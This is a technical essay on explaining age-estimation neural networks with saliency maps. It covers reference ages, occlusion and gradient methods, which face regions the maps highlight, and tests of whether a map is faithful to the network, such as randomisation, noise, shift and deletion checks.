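To explain why a classifier labelled a picture "cat", a method can compare the classifier's score with the threshold at which the label would change. An age prediction has no such threshold, so a predicted age of 61 has no natural point of comparison.

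*Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the effect of the reference value with an auction that has bids of 1,100 and 900. If the reference price is zero, each bidder deserves about half the credit for the selling price. If the reference price is 1,000 because the seller won't accept less, the bidder who offered 1,100 deserves all the credit for the extra 100.

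In the toy regressor without age spots, comparing the 61-year prediction with e = h = 0 gives 36 years for wrinkles and 5 for hair. A typical 60-year-old might have e = h = 0.8, for which the regressor predicts exactly 60. Compared with that face, the attributions are:

- wrinkles: 40 × (0.9 − 0.8) = +4 years
- grey hair: 10 × (0.5 − 0.8) = −3 years

The contributions add up to the one-year difference between 61 and 60. The contribution from hair has changed sign because this person is greyer than someone with no grey hair but less grey than a typical 60-year-old.

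Discarding the signs would hide the fact that hair lowered the predicted age. With absolute values, the map shows 4 for wrinkles and 3 for hair, so a reader could conclude that hair made the person look older, or only that it mattered almost as much as wrinkles. With only positive values, hair disappears and the map appears to explain a difference of four years instead of one.

Adjusting the earlier explanation doesn't work either. Rescaling 36 and 5 to sum to 1 gives about 0.9 and 0.1, so the value for hair stays positive. Subtracting 60 from the regressor's output doesn't change the gradients, because the derivative of a constant is zero.

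Even with a fixed reference age, the explanation depends on the reference face, because many faces share the same predicted age. A face with e = 0.9 and h = 0.4 also gets an estimate of 60. Compared with that face, wrinkles contribute nothing and hair contributes +1 year. Averaging the explanations over both reference faces gives +2 for wrinkles and −1 for hair. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows that, with several baselines, the attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction for the baselines. An auditor could therefore use a varied set of faces that the network estimates to be 60, although the mix of faces would still affect the result.

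The purpose of the audit can suggest a reference age. For an age check with a challenge age of 25, the auditor may want to know why an estimate fell above or below 25. If the reference is instead the person's true age, the attributions add up to the signed error, which is +6 years for a 55-year-old whose age the toy regressor estimates as 61. These attributions don't show which feature caused the error, because different reference faces would divide the six years differently.

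### Three faces and three reference ages

Letzgus and colleagues tested reference ages on a network that estimates age from faces. They used about 20,000 aligned photographs of 200 by 200 pixels, with more young people than old. A VGG-16 network already trained on everyday photographs extracted features from each image. A layer of 256 neurons and a final linear layer then turned the features into an age. For comparison, they trained a classifier to predict whether a person was older than 50.

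They chose LRP because it needs only one backward pass, but standard LRP has no good way to include a reference age. Subtracting 40 from the output changes only the constant in the last layer, and the explanation of everything else stays essentially the same. The researchers therefore restructured the top of the network in two steps:

1. They split the activations in the last hidden layer into a part that accounts for the reference age and a remainder to explain. To find the first part, they subtracted the same amount from every activation, replaced negative results with zero, and adjusted the amount until what was left produced the reference age.
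2. They replaced each of the 256 neurons with three, arranged so that the network's output was still exactly the original prediction minus the reference age. LRP could then pass the remainder back to the pixels.

Suppose the reference age is 40, and two neurons, each with a weight of 1, contribute 50 and 11 years to a prediction of 61. Subtracting 10.5 from both leaves 39.5 and 0.5, which add up to 40. Each neuron therefore gets credit for 10.5 of the remaining 21 years, although the first contributed far more to the prediction. Simple scaling would have given them 17.2 and 3.8 years. The researchers intended this effect because large activations tend to represent coarse differences, and removing most of them brings out finer ones.

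Restructuring takes advantage of the property that Sundararajan and colleagues criticise. It changes the network's internal structure, and therefore the LRP map, without changing the network's predictions. The map therefore partly reflects the researchers' rule for splitting the activations. For faces that looked younger than the reference age, the researchers used a modified rule that treats positive and negative weights differently.

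Letzgus and colleagues checked the approach against Shapley values on five small datasets with 4 to 13 input features. The average error was more than 22% lower with restructuring than with scaling the LRP scores. This supports the method for small networks, but the researchers could not repeat the comparison on their age network because calculating exact Shapley values for every pixel of a face would take far too long.

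They then made maps for three people aged 1, 50 and 96, using reference ages of 10, 40 and 80. Regions that raised the estimate above the reference age were red, and regions that lowered it were blue. The scores added up only approximately to the difference between the predicted and reference ages.

Nearly all of the 96-year-old's face was red with a reference age of 10, but mainly the area around the eyes was red with a reference age of 80. The 50-year-old's face had no strong scores with a reference age of 40, which the researchers took to mean that it had no features unusual for that age group. But the scores may be weak only because they add up to a small difference.

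For the baby, the estimate was below the reference age of 10 mostly because of the eye region. At higher reference ages, the hairline and hat became more important. Letzgus and colleagues suggest that the network may have associated the hat with greater age because the hat resembled white hair.

These examples show that a different reference age can substantially change the map of a single prediction, and one clear case is enough to establish that. They do not show how often the network relies on the eyes, because the researchers selected the faces and people in their nineties were probably rare in the training data. They also do not show that the hat affected the estimate in the way suggested. Testing that would require removing the hat and running the network again. With only one person at each age, the examples cannot be used to assess differences between races or genders.

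Letzgus, Müller and Montavon (2024), in *XpertAI*, later used the same data and network design to examine a larger group. They divided each predicted age into the first 38.5 years, the next 38.5, and anything above 77, so an estimate of 80 consists of 38.5, 38.5 and 3 years. They could then explain the last part alone, which amounts to asking why the estimate was above 77. They averaged the maps of everyone with an estimate above 77.

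The area around the eyes again raised the estimates. The mouth raised them in the standard map, but lowered them in the map for the range above 77. When the researchers covered each person's eyes with those of an average face from the dataset, the estimates consistently fell. Covering the mouth in the same way raised many of them, which is consistent with the map for the range above 77 but not with the standard map.

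## Which parts of the face the maps highlight

Most published maps of age networks highlight the eyes and the centre of the face. They vary more for the mouth, the hair and the faces of older people. Some of this variation comes from the networks themselves, and some from the methods and image crops that researchers used.

The maps in the previous section came from gradients or from relevance passed back through the network. To make an occlusion map, a researcher covers one part of the photograph, runs the network again, records how the output changes, and repeats this across the image. The method works even on a commercial system that returns only an age.

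The recorded change may be a shift in the estimated age, a rise in the MAE over many faces, or a drop in a classifier's confidence, and these can give different maps. If covering a 30-year-old's mouth lowers the estimate from 33 to 27, the absolute error is still three years. A map of changes in error would therefore leave the mouth blank, despite the six-year shift in the estimate.

### Strips, squares and eye corners

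Rothe, Timofte and Van Gool, who developed DEX, published an early occlusion map in *Deep expectation of real and apparent age from a single image without facial landmarks* (2016). They replaced one horizontal or vertical strip at a time, each a tenth of the image wide, with the matching part of an average image, and measured the MAE on 1,136 photographs labelled with apparent age. Hiding the eyes raised the error most, followed by the upper lip and the base of the nose.

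Vertical strips had less effect, probably because a strip over one eye leaves the other visible. Occlusion can understate the importance of information that appears twice. If creases on the forehead and beside the eyes indicate the same age, covering only one of these areas may change the prediction little. Rothe and colleagues also covered blocks at random positions. The MAE stayed low when a block hid less than a fifth of the image and rose rapidly when it hid more than two-fifths.

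Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Expectation of Label Distribution for Facial Age and Attractiveness Estimation*, tested DLDL-v2, a smaller convolutional network that gives each age a probability and predicts the average weighted by those probabilities. They covered part of each test photograph with a square, in 49 positions, or a horizontal stripe, in seven. On the 1,978 test images of ChaLearn16, a collection labelled with apparent ages, the error rose most when the area around the nose was covered, followed by the area around the eyes. The forehead, mouth and chin also mattered.

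Rothe and colleagues had found the eyes most important, but the two studies used different networks, photographs and patches. Facial symmetry may explain part of the difference. Each square was a seventh of the image wide, so it could hide one eye and leave the other visible, whereas the nose has no duplicate.

In *PhotoAgeClock*, Bobrov, Georgievskaya and colleagues (2018) trained and tested a convolutional regressor on 8,414 close-up photographs of eye corners, all from white women aged 20 to 80. Its MAE was 2.3 years. When the researchers blacked out only the eye, the estimates hardly changed. When they also covered the eyelid and the corner, the estimate for a 50-year-old fell to the age the network returned for a completely black image.

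These results show that eye corners contain enough information for accurate age estimates in this population. The photographs contained no mouths, so the results can't be used to conclude that eyes matter more than mouths. A network that receives the whole face may rely on other features.

### Occlusion maps on one standard face

Occlusion maps of different people are hard to average, because the same pixel may fall on an eye in one photograph and on a cheek in another. John, Balasubramanian and Jawahar (2021), in *Canonical Saliency Maps*, solved this by transferring every map to one neutral, front-facing face. Their method has three steps:

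1. Software fits a three-dimensional face model to the photograph and to the standard face, so that each point on one has a counterpart on the other.
2. It blacks out a small patch around a point in the photograph and records how much the classifier's confidence in the correct class drops.
3. It adds that drop to the matching patch on the standard face, then divides each pixel's total by the number of patches that covered it.

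The division corrects for the shape of the face. Points crowd together at the sides, where the surface curves away from the camera, so a simple sum exaggerates those areas. Without the correction, the nose did not stand out in the researchers' example, although it was important to the prediction.

John and colleagues applied the method to 22,000 photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and averaged the results. For face recognition, the pattern was clear after 100 images and practically unchanged after 1,000. They did not report the same test for age prediction, which may need more images if the important regions change over a lifetime. A stable average can still be wrong, because averaging removes random variation but not an error that affects every map.

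John and colleagues compared five networks with the same VGG-16 design. The recognition network relied mainly on the triangle formed by the eyes and nose, the head-pose network on the nose, and the expression network on the area between the eyebrows. The gender network relied on the corners of the eyes. The age map covered many parts of the face. They suggest that the age network may have used wrinkles, a receding hairline and the tightness of the skin around the eyes and jaw, but a map of locations isn't enough to confirm which of these the network used.

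The mapping method and network design stayed the same, so the differences between the five maps probably reflect what each network had learned. The broad age map is therefore less likely to be only a by-product of centering the face in every picture.

John and colleagues trained the age network as a classifier that chooses between ten-year bins, whereas an auditor would normally examine a regressor. The labels were age estimates from another network, DEX, rather than known ages, so the classifier learned to imitate DEX. It chose the right bin for 61.72% of test images.

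The bins also affect the map. Suppose covering one patch moves a face's apparent age from 39 to 41, while covering another moves it from 31 to 38. The first change crosses a boundary between bins and could sharply reduce the classifier's confidence. The second is larger but stays within one bin, so it might have little effect. The map would not show in either case whether the covered feature had made the person look older or younger.

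To test their maps, John and colleagues darkened the highlighted parts of each photograph and measured the drop in confidence. Their maps produced larger drops than Grad-CAM and two of its variants on all five tasks, including age. The test favours their method because it also builds its maps from the effects of covering parts of the photograph.

They also compared averaging with no alignment of the faces, with alignment by a few landmarks, and with their own point-by-point matching. On another photograph collection, point-by-point matching gave the best results on every measure. An auditor who averages maps on ordinary aligned crops may therefore blur small features, since aligning the eyes, nose and mouth does not align the jaws and foreheads.

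### Make-up and the gender map

The gender map surprised John and colleagues, who had expected the mouth, jaw and cheeks to matter because of facial hair and bone structure. They suspected that the network had learned to associate eye make-up with women, since celebrities often wear it in photographs.

They checked this on a few internet pictures of people with and without eye make-up. In every case, the network was less confident that a man was male when he wore make-up. The predicted gender sometimes changed, especially for East Asian men. Women also received lower "female" scores without make-up, but the drop was smaller.

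The check supports the idea that make-up affects this network's gender classifications. But it used too few pictures to establish how much of the highlighting at the eye corners comes from make-up, and eye shape or eyebrows could also contribute. The check also provides no direct evidence about age estimates. An auditor who suspects that make-up causes women's larger age errors would have to run a similar test on the age regressor.

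### Gradient-based maps

Gradient-based and relevance-propagation maps also tend to highlight the eyes, but many of these studies show only a few faces. In *Identifying individual facial expressions by deconstructing a neural network*, Arbabzadah, Montavon and colleagues (2016) applied LRP to an age-group classifier and discussed the maps for two older people, too few to show how common the highlighted features are. Sagging eyelids were the strongest sign of age. Wrinkles near the eyes and one person's earlobe also contributed, while grey hair mattered only sometimes.

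Bárdos-Deák, Király and Kerepesi (2026), in *Improving Face Age Prediction by Using Multiple-Angle Photos*, trained ResNet-50 convolutional regressors on police-style photographs of prisoners in Illinois. They averaged Grad-CAM maps over a test set of 9,291 people and over a collection of 130 people. The nose, mouth and eyes were among the most important areas in both.

The researchers combined maps from all layers, whereas standard Grad-CAM uses one late layer. Early layers tend to respond to edges, so the average may partly trace facial outlines. About 93% of the prisoners were men, so if the network relied on different regions for women, that would barely affect the overall average.

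Bárdos-Deák and colleagues also trained a network on side views alone. Its MAE was 3.7 years, compared with 3.1 for the front-view network, although a side view hides about half the face. Combining the two predictions reduced the error to 2.88 years. Age information is therefore spread widely enough that a network can do nearly as well without many of the areas highlighted in front views. An area that a map highlights may be important to one trained network but not necessary for estimating age.

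Go, Marqueses and colleagues (2026), in *Apparent Age Estimation*, trained several networks similar to DEX and made maps for people grouped by race and gender. The centre of the face was usually most important, but the forehead or neck stood out in some groups. They chose only one face for each age group, so these differences could come from the individuals, their poses or their hairstyles. Some estimates for younger people were wrong by as much as ten years even though the maps highlighted seemingly appropriate facial features, so a plausible map is poor evidence that an estimate is accurate.

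### Attention maps and transformers

Another kind of map comes from networks that use attention, the mechanism transformers use to mix information between parts of an image. *LRA-GNN* (2025) describes a network that treats parts of the face as connected points and uses attention to combine them. Its attention maps covered the eyes, mouth, nose and some wrinkles, and they covered a larger area than a simpler version's maps. The paper presents this as proof that the network captures more useful information.

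That conclusion is too strong. Attention weights describe how much information the network mixes from each place. They don't show whether the information raises or lowers the estimated age, or whether later layers use it much. A larger highlighted area could also include irrelevant details.

In SwinAge, Athar and colleagues use channel attention after the transformer layers. It assigns weights to learned patterns rather than to parts of the image, so the weights alone can't show which part of a face mattered.

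An auditor can compute gradient maps for both transformers and convolutional networks. *Bridging the gap in FER* (2025), a study of networks that recognise facial expressions, aligned the gradient maps of individual photographs to a common face layout and averaged them for each expression. An earlier version of the method typically ran the network over 1,000 times per photograph, whereas a gradient map needs a single pass. An auditor could average the maps of an age network in the same way.

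### Younger and older faces

The highlighted areas may also change with a person's age. Gao and colleagues made a second kind of map for DLDL-v2, using example faces from three stages of life. *TimeMachine* (2025) describes a system that edits a face to look a chosen age. The system's attention maps show where it uses information about the target age, so they are only indirectly relevant to age estimation.

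| Source | Young | Middle | Old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | space between the eyes (ages 0–3) | eyes, nose, mouth (20–35) | forehead, brows, eyes, nose (65 and over) |
| *TimeMachine* | hair, eyes, mouth | not reported | forehead, cheeks, jawline |

Both sets of maps highlight the forehead in older faces, but Gao and colleagues' maps also highlight the brows, eyes and nose, while *TimeMachine* reports the cheeks and jawline. The tasks may explain the difference, since one is to make a face look older and the other is to estimate its age. The ages in ChaLearn16 also cluster around 2 and 26, so DLDL-v2 probably had fewer older faces to learn from.

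When Bobrov and colleagues covered increasing amounts of the image in an occlusion test, the age estimate for a 62-year-old fell more slowly than the estimate for a 50-year-old. They found the same trend across 165 pairs of eye photographs. They attribute this to wrinkles spreading more evenly over the skin in old age, so that covering one area leaves more evidence elsewhere. If so, several regions could each be enough to support a high estimate, and different networks might rely on different regions.

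The method behind Gao and colleagues' map makes its colours harder to interpret. DLDL-v2 produces one activation map for each possible age, showing where the image supports that age. The researchers weighted these maps by the predicted probabilities and added them:

S = Σₖ pₖAᵏ

Gao and colleagues' map is the sum of the maps Aᵏ for each age k, weighted by pₖ, the probability of that age. Suppose the network gives a 50% probability to 30 and a 50% probability to 40, so its estimate is 35. The combined map adds half of each age's map, so it highlights support for both ages without showing that more support for 40 would raise the estimate and more support for 30 would lower it. To show what pushes the estimate up or down, the weight of each map should be pₖ × (k − 35), which is +2.5 for age 40 and −2.5 for age 30.

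### The mouth and the hair

Some of the disagreement about the mouth may also arise because some results don't show whether a region raises or lowers the age estimate. Rothe and colleagues found that hiding the area around the upper lip increased the error, and Bárdos-Deák and colleagues found the mouth important with Grad-CAM, but neither result shows the direction of the effect. In the XpertAI test described earlier, covering the mouth raised many of the highest age estimates. Two studies could therefore both find the mouth important even if it raised estimates in one network and lowered them in the other.

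Evidence about hair is weaker. Grey hair was only sometimes relevant in Arbabzadah and colleagues' examples, and the hat in the LRP example of a baby may have resembled white hair. Crops also vary in how much hair they include, and a network can use the hairline or neck only if the crop is wide enough to show them. If hair is missing from a map, the auditor should first check whether it was in the network's input.

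### Effects of the network, the method and the crop

Training alone can change a map considerably. *Understanding and Comparing Deep Neural Networks for Age and Gender Classification* (Lapuschkin, Müller and colleagues, 2017) uses LRP to compare two VGG-16 age classifiers on Adience, a collection of 26,580 varied photographs sorted into eight age groups. One classifier was first trained to recognise everyday objects, and the other was first trained to predict age on IMDB-WIKI.

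The maps for the classifier previously trained to predict age concentrated more on facial features, while the other classifier's maps more often highlighted clothing and the background. The first classifier's best accuracy was 62.8%, compared with 56.5% for the second. Both used the same network design, photographs and mapping method, so the difference probably came from the earlier training, although the maps cover only a few example faces.

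The regions a map highlights may also depend on whether the network predicts real age or apparent age, which is how old a person looks to viewers. In *Apparent and real age estimation in still images with deep residual regressors*, Agustsson, Timofte and colleagues (2017) trained one network to predict apparent age on APPA-REAL and a second to predict the remaining difference from real age. They hoped the second would pick up facial features that apparent age misses. Combining the two gave the best real-age estimates of the networks they tested. A map of the second network's output could help an auditor look for those features, whereas a map of a single real-age prediction would mix them with the signs that viewers notice.

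The mapping method can also make different networks look more alike than they are. John and colleagues compared several mapping methods on face recognition and found that Grad-CAM and its variants mostly highlighted a vague area in the middle of the face.

A highlighted patch at the center of the face doesn't prove that the network relied on the pixels beneath it. Grad-CAM enlarges its coarse grid as if each cell depended only on the area it covers, but *FAME* (2026) shows that in deep networks each cell responds to a much larger part of the image. A cell over the nose could therefore contain information from the eyes and mouth. The many reports that the nose is important would be more convincing if they all came from occlusion tests such as Gao and colleagues'.

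How the photographs are prepared also matters. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared simple rotation with an alignment method that shifted facial landmarks towards fixed positions. Landmark alignment tended to stretch faces vertically, especially those of children, whose proportions differ from adults'. The researchers show five infants whom a classifier placed in the correct age group after rotation but in an older group after landmark alignment. If an auditor sees a strong response around an infant's forehead or chin, the stretching may be partly responsible.

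Image resolution limits what a network can use. PhotoAgeClock received 299 by 299 pixels for a single eye corner, about seven times as many as SwinAge receives for an entire face. When Bobrov and colleagues changed the resolution of 25 test images, their network greatly overestimated ages at the lower resolution and greatly underestimated them at the higher one. They concluded that it relied heavily on skin texture. A small crop of the whole face may lose much of that texture.

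## Checking whether a map reflects the network

A saliency map is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the network uses. A map that highlights the eyes may be faithful, or it may highlight them only because they have sharp outlines, which show up in almost any processed photograph. Nobody knows the correct map of a real network, so an auditor can only check whether a map behaves as a faithful one would. It makes sense to start with checks that can rule out a method altogether, and then test claims about particular parts of the face.

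### Randomising the weights

If a map reflects what a network has learned, erasing that learning should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the last layer's weights with random numbers and recomputed the map for the same image. Then they randomised the next layer down, and so on until the whole network was random. They also randomised single layers while leaving the rest intact.

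"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested whether maps change when a network's weights are randomized. The largest network it tested was Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the weights did. Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient map that discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, produced nearly the same picture whatever the weights. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies that picture by a Grad-CAM map.

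Integrated Gradients and gradient times input were harder to judge. Their maps still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. The maps were also still similar to the originals by Spearman rank correlation (1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order, 0 if the rankings are unrelated) when the researchers used absolute values. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

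For example, a cheek pixel might have a brightness of 0.9 and an eyebrow pixel 0.1. If their gradients in the trained network are 2 and −5, gradient times input gives 1.8 and −0.5. If their gradients in the randomised network are −4 and 3, it gives −3.6 and 0.3. Both signs have flipped, but the cheek still has the larger absolute value because it is brighter. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured this effect by computing Integrated Gradients with and without the final multiplication by the input. Without it, the maps of the trained and randomised networks were only about half as similar. They recommend that users compare both versions.

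There is no agreed pass mark, and the result can depend on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which describes a transformer tested on medical images, compared one kind of map before and after randomisation. The cosine similarity was 0.963, which alone would suggest a clear failure, but the most important tenth of the image in each map overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would produce. Cosine similarity tends to be high for any two smooth maps without negative values.

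Another common measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), has the opposite problem. It compares matching patches of two maps:

SSIM = [(2μ₁μ₂ + c) / (μ₁² + μ₂² + c)] × [(2σ₁₂ + d) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + d)]

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the patches' average values, σ₁² and σ₂² their variances, σ₁₂ their covariance, and c and d small constants. Binder, Weber and colleagues point out in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) that two maps of pure noise have a covariance of about zero, which makes the score small. A method that produced only noise would therefore pass the check. Plain gradients of deep networks resemble noise, so this may explain part of their success.

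Binder and colleagues also object that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network intact. They randomised VGG-16 from layer 12 upwards and found that a lake and some grass stayed unimportant in LRP maps, while the outline of a fish stayed prominent. If the lower layers don't respond to a plain background, the layers above them can't either, so a faithful map should leave it blank before and after randomisation. When the researchers covered highlighted regions with a blurred copy of the image, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did better than the gradient-based methods that had scored higher in the randomisation test.

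This objection would apply strongly to a network like SwinAge, which took about four-fifths of its weights from face recognition. Randomising only what it learned about age would leave most of its facial features in place, so an auditor should judge the map after randomising every layer. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports its results this way. It leaves out SSIM, citing Binder and colleagues, and uses the rank correlation of absolute values and a comparison of edge directions. An auditor who wants to know whether a region raises or lowers the predicted age should add the signed correlation.

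### Retraining on shuffled ages

The randomisation test shows whether a map depends on the network's weights, but not whether it depends on the relationship between faces and ages. To check that, the auditor shuffles the ages among the training photographs, trains the same network design again and compares the two networks' maps. The new network can only memorise which age goes with which photograph. Adebayo and colleagues ran a version of this test with shuffled class labels on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothes. Their networks reached over 95% accuracy on the training images but did no better than chance on new ones.

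| Method | After randomising the weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | changed | changed substantially |
| Grad-CAM | changed | changed, with more disconnected patches |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | looked similar, but the signs changed | signs changed, but the digit was still visible |
| Guided Backpropagation | almost unchanged | changed somewhat, but still highlighted plausible parts |

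Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake an Integrated Gradients map from a network trained on shuffled labels for a legitimate explanation. If an age map still highlights the eyes when the network is trained on shuffled ages, the highlighting does not show that the original network learned to predict age from the eyes.

Retraining the network takes a lot of computation and requires the training data, while randomising its weights requires access to them. An auditor of a commercial system may therefore be unable to run either test.

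*Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls both tests necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass them and still be uninformative for the task.

### Edges and aligned faces

Guided Backpropagation maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained network. Adebayo and colleagues explain the resemblance using a network with one small convolutional filter, whose response at each position is either on or off. Across an evenly lit area, the on-off pattern is the same everywhere, so every pixel has the same gradient. The pattern differs at an edge, so the edge stands out in the gradient map even if the filter's weights are random. The researchers suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

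The strongest edges on a face are at the eyelids, eyebrows, nostrils, lips and hairline, while the cheeks are much smoother. A map that tracks only edges will therefore highlight the eyes and mouth, where people also expect to find signs of age. Averaging thousands of these maps from aligned faces makes the result more convincing because it produces a clean pattern of eyes, nose and mouth. Eyeliner would strengthen the pattern around the eyes. The studies whose gradient-based maps highlight the eyes are thus less persuasive than those that covered the eyes and measured the effect.

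Alignment also makes the randomisation test harder to interpret. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the test's outcome depends on the task. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map of the trained network should highlight the digit, and a map of a random network may well do the same. ImageNet photographs have a milder version of this problem because they tend to show one centred object.

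Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which a correct map had to differ from a random network's map. In one, they cut off the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell cut digits from whole ones. In another, images contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle, and separate networks learned to identify either the digit or the shape. They also put two ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, where only one determined the label. Guided Backpropagation now highlighted the relevant object and gave a different map for the random network, as the plain gradient did. The evidence is mainly example maps for artificial tasks, but it shows that Guided Backpropagation doesn't always ignore the network's weights.

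If a face map stays the same when the network's weights are randomised, the method may be ignoring the weights. The trained and random networks may instead respond to the same places, because an aligned face crop is also a single centred object. In either case, the map would look the same if the network had never learned anything about age, so it can't help an audit explain the network's age errors.

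The auditor could follow Yona and Greenfeld by adding a small grey square to each photograph and training a network to predict a number from the square's brightness alone. If a saliency map of that network highlighted the eyes, the map would be wrong. A method that passes this test could still miss cues the auditor has not thought of.

### Small noise

A map is stable if it changes little when the image changes in ways that barely affect the prediction. To measure stability, the auditor adds faint noise to copies of a photograph, keeps the copies whose predicted age changes by less than a chosen amount, such as 0.1 years, and computes their maps. The maps should vary much less between copies of one photograph than between the groups the auditor wants to compare.

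*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) tested 512 ImageNet photographs that a network had classified correctly. Every pixel was randomly raised or lowered by 8 brightness levels, a change that is barely visible. On average, less than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels were still in the top 1,000 afterwards, whether the maps were made with plain gradients, Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP.

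Changes designed to alter the map distorted it more. In one photograph of a lorry, the researchers moved the highlighting to a cloud above it without changing the predicted label. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to manipulate. Random noise, by contrast, did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps. An auditor who adds up the attributions in each region of the face may therefore get stable results even though the ranking of individual pixels is unstable.

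A large change doesn't necessarily mean that the map is wrong. For a small change δ to the image, the gradient map G changes by approximately

G(x + δ) − G(x) ≈ Hδ

where H contains the second derivatives, which describe how quickly the gradients themselves change. In the toy regressor with wrinkles and grey hair, H is zero and noise has no effect on the map. In a deep network, H can be large. Ghorbani and colleagues stress that both maps may then be accurate, and that the network's sensitivity is what changes from one image to the next. But a map like that is still a poor basis for statements about a person's face, because a second photograph might give a different answer.

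Stability alone is weak evidence of faithfulness, since even an edge detector is very stable. In Kokhlikyan and colleagues' experiments on ten images, Integrated Gradients had an instability score of 0.29 for the trained network and 0.32 for the fully randomised one, so its maps were almost as stable when the network had learned nothing. The stability check still complements the randomisation check, because it rejects pure noise, which can pass the randomisation check, while the randomisation check rejects the edge detector.

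### A constant shift

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) tested the stability of saliency maps by storing MNIST images on a brightness scale from −1 to 0 instead of 0 to 1 and adjusting the constants in the network's first layer to compensate. For a neuron with weights w and constant b, a brightness shift of m makes the new constant b − w·m. Every later number in the network, including the prediction, stays the same.

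Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation gave identical maps for both versions, but gradient times input, LRP and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline did not. SmoothGrad gave identical maps only when the method it averaged did.

The toy regressor, age = 20 + 40e + 10h, shows why. If the wrinkle score e runs from −1 to 0 instead of 0 to 1, the formula becomes age = 60 + 40e + 10h, and the 61-year-old's score changes from 0.9 to −0.1. The prediction is still 61, but gradient times input now attributes −4 years to wrinkles instead of +36, because a score of zero now means maximum wrinkles rather than none.

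Both numbers are correct, but they are measured against different baselines. The test therefore reveals an unstated choice of baseline more than an arithmetic mistake. An auditor should describe the baseline as a picture rather than a number, because the picture that zero represents depends on how the software prepares photographs.

Using a black image as the baseline solved the problem for Integrated Gradients when the shift was the same for every pixel, because the baseline shifted along with the photograph. It failed when Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard pattern and compensated for it in the same way. Because they kept a uniform baseline, the pattern appeared in the map even though it had no influence on the prediction. Adding the pattern to the baseline too would have cancelled it out.

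A method can pass this check and still miss something important, as the plain gradient does with saturated features.

### Hiding the highlighted region

A deletion test checks a map against the network's predictions. The auditor covers the region that the map highlights and records the change in predicted age. The result means little without a control, because covering almost any part of a face may change the estimate.

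In an invented example, a map highlights the eyes of a person with a predicted age of 61. Covering the eyes lowers the estimate by 9 years, to 52. Covering randomly placed patches with the same total area lowers it by 7 years on average, so only the remaining 2 years are evidence that the map reflects the network. Even that evidence is weak if the drop varies widely between random placements. If it ranges from 3 to 11 years, for example, a drop of 9 is not unusual. A reasonable pass criterion would be that covering the highlighted region has a larger effect than at least 95 of 100 random placements.

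The random patches should also be similar in shape to the highlighted ones and lie on the face. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) replaced pixels with blurred ones in the order given by Grad-CAM and averaged the network's confidence over the whole process. The average was 0.081, compared with 0.211 when the order was random. The paper concludes that the network relies on the highlighted region, but some of the difference may arise because Grad-CAM's order blurs whole patches, whereas a random order blurs scattered pixels and leaves much of the hand's shape visible at first.

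For regression, Letzgus and colleagues used a score that covers the whole map. They replaced parts of the input in order of their attributions, plotted the prediction after each step, and measured the area between this curve and a straight line from the original prediction to the prediction for the replacement. The line represents a random order. For example, if a face predicted to be 61 is gradually replaced with one predicted to be 41, the line is at 51 halfway through. If following the map's order has already lowered the prediction to 45, the gap at that point is 6 years. They then repeated the process in reverse order and added the two areas. They applied this score to digits, wine ratings and other standard datasets, but not to their age network.

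*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) removes the least important pixels first. If the map is faithful, the prediction should stay close to the original for as long as possible. This version of the test is useful for faces because it can show whether the highlighted region is enough for the estimate, whereas covering the region shows only whether the network can make the estimate without it.

The usual scores also leave out the reference age. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) points out that deletion tests for classifiers check an explanation of why the prediction was "husky", but not of why it was "husky" rather than "shih-tzu". The paper proposes measuring how the difference between the two probabilities changes as the highlighted regions are removed. The equivalent test for age is whether covering a highlighted region moves the estimate towards the reference age.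 If a map is meant to explain why the estimate was 61 rather than 40, a fall to 52 supports it but a rise to 70 does not, even though both are changes of 9 years.

### Unnatural faces and how to fill the gap

A face with a black bar over its eyes is unlike anything in the network's training data. The estimate may change because the bar hides information about age, or because the network responds unpredictably to black bars. The random patches correct for the second effect only if the network responds to unfamiliar patches the same way wherever they appear.

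Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, showed how much the choice of fill for removed patches matters. They compared seven kinds of saliency map for a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. On 116 test scans, they removed patches in each map's order and recorded the network's average confidence. A lower average means that the map ranked the important patches higher.

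| What replaced the patches | Random order | Grad-CAM order | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, far outside the normal range | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.008 |
| White, far outside the normal range | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.077 |
| The darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.153 |
| Nothing: the transformer skipped the patches | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.176 |

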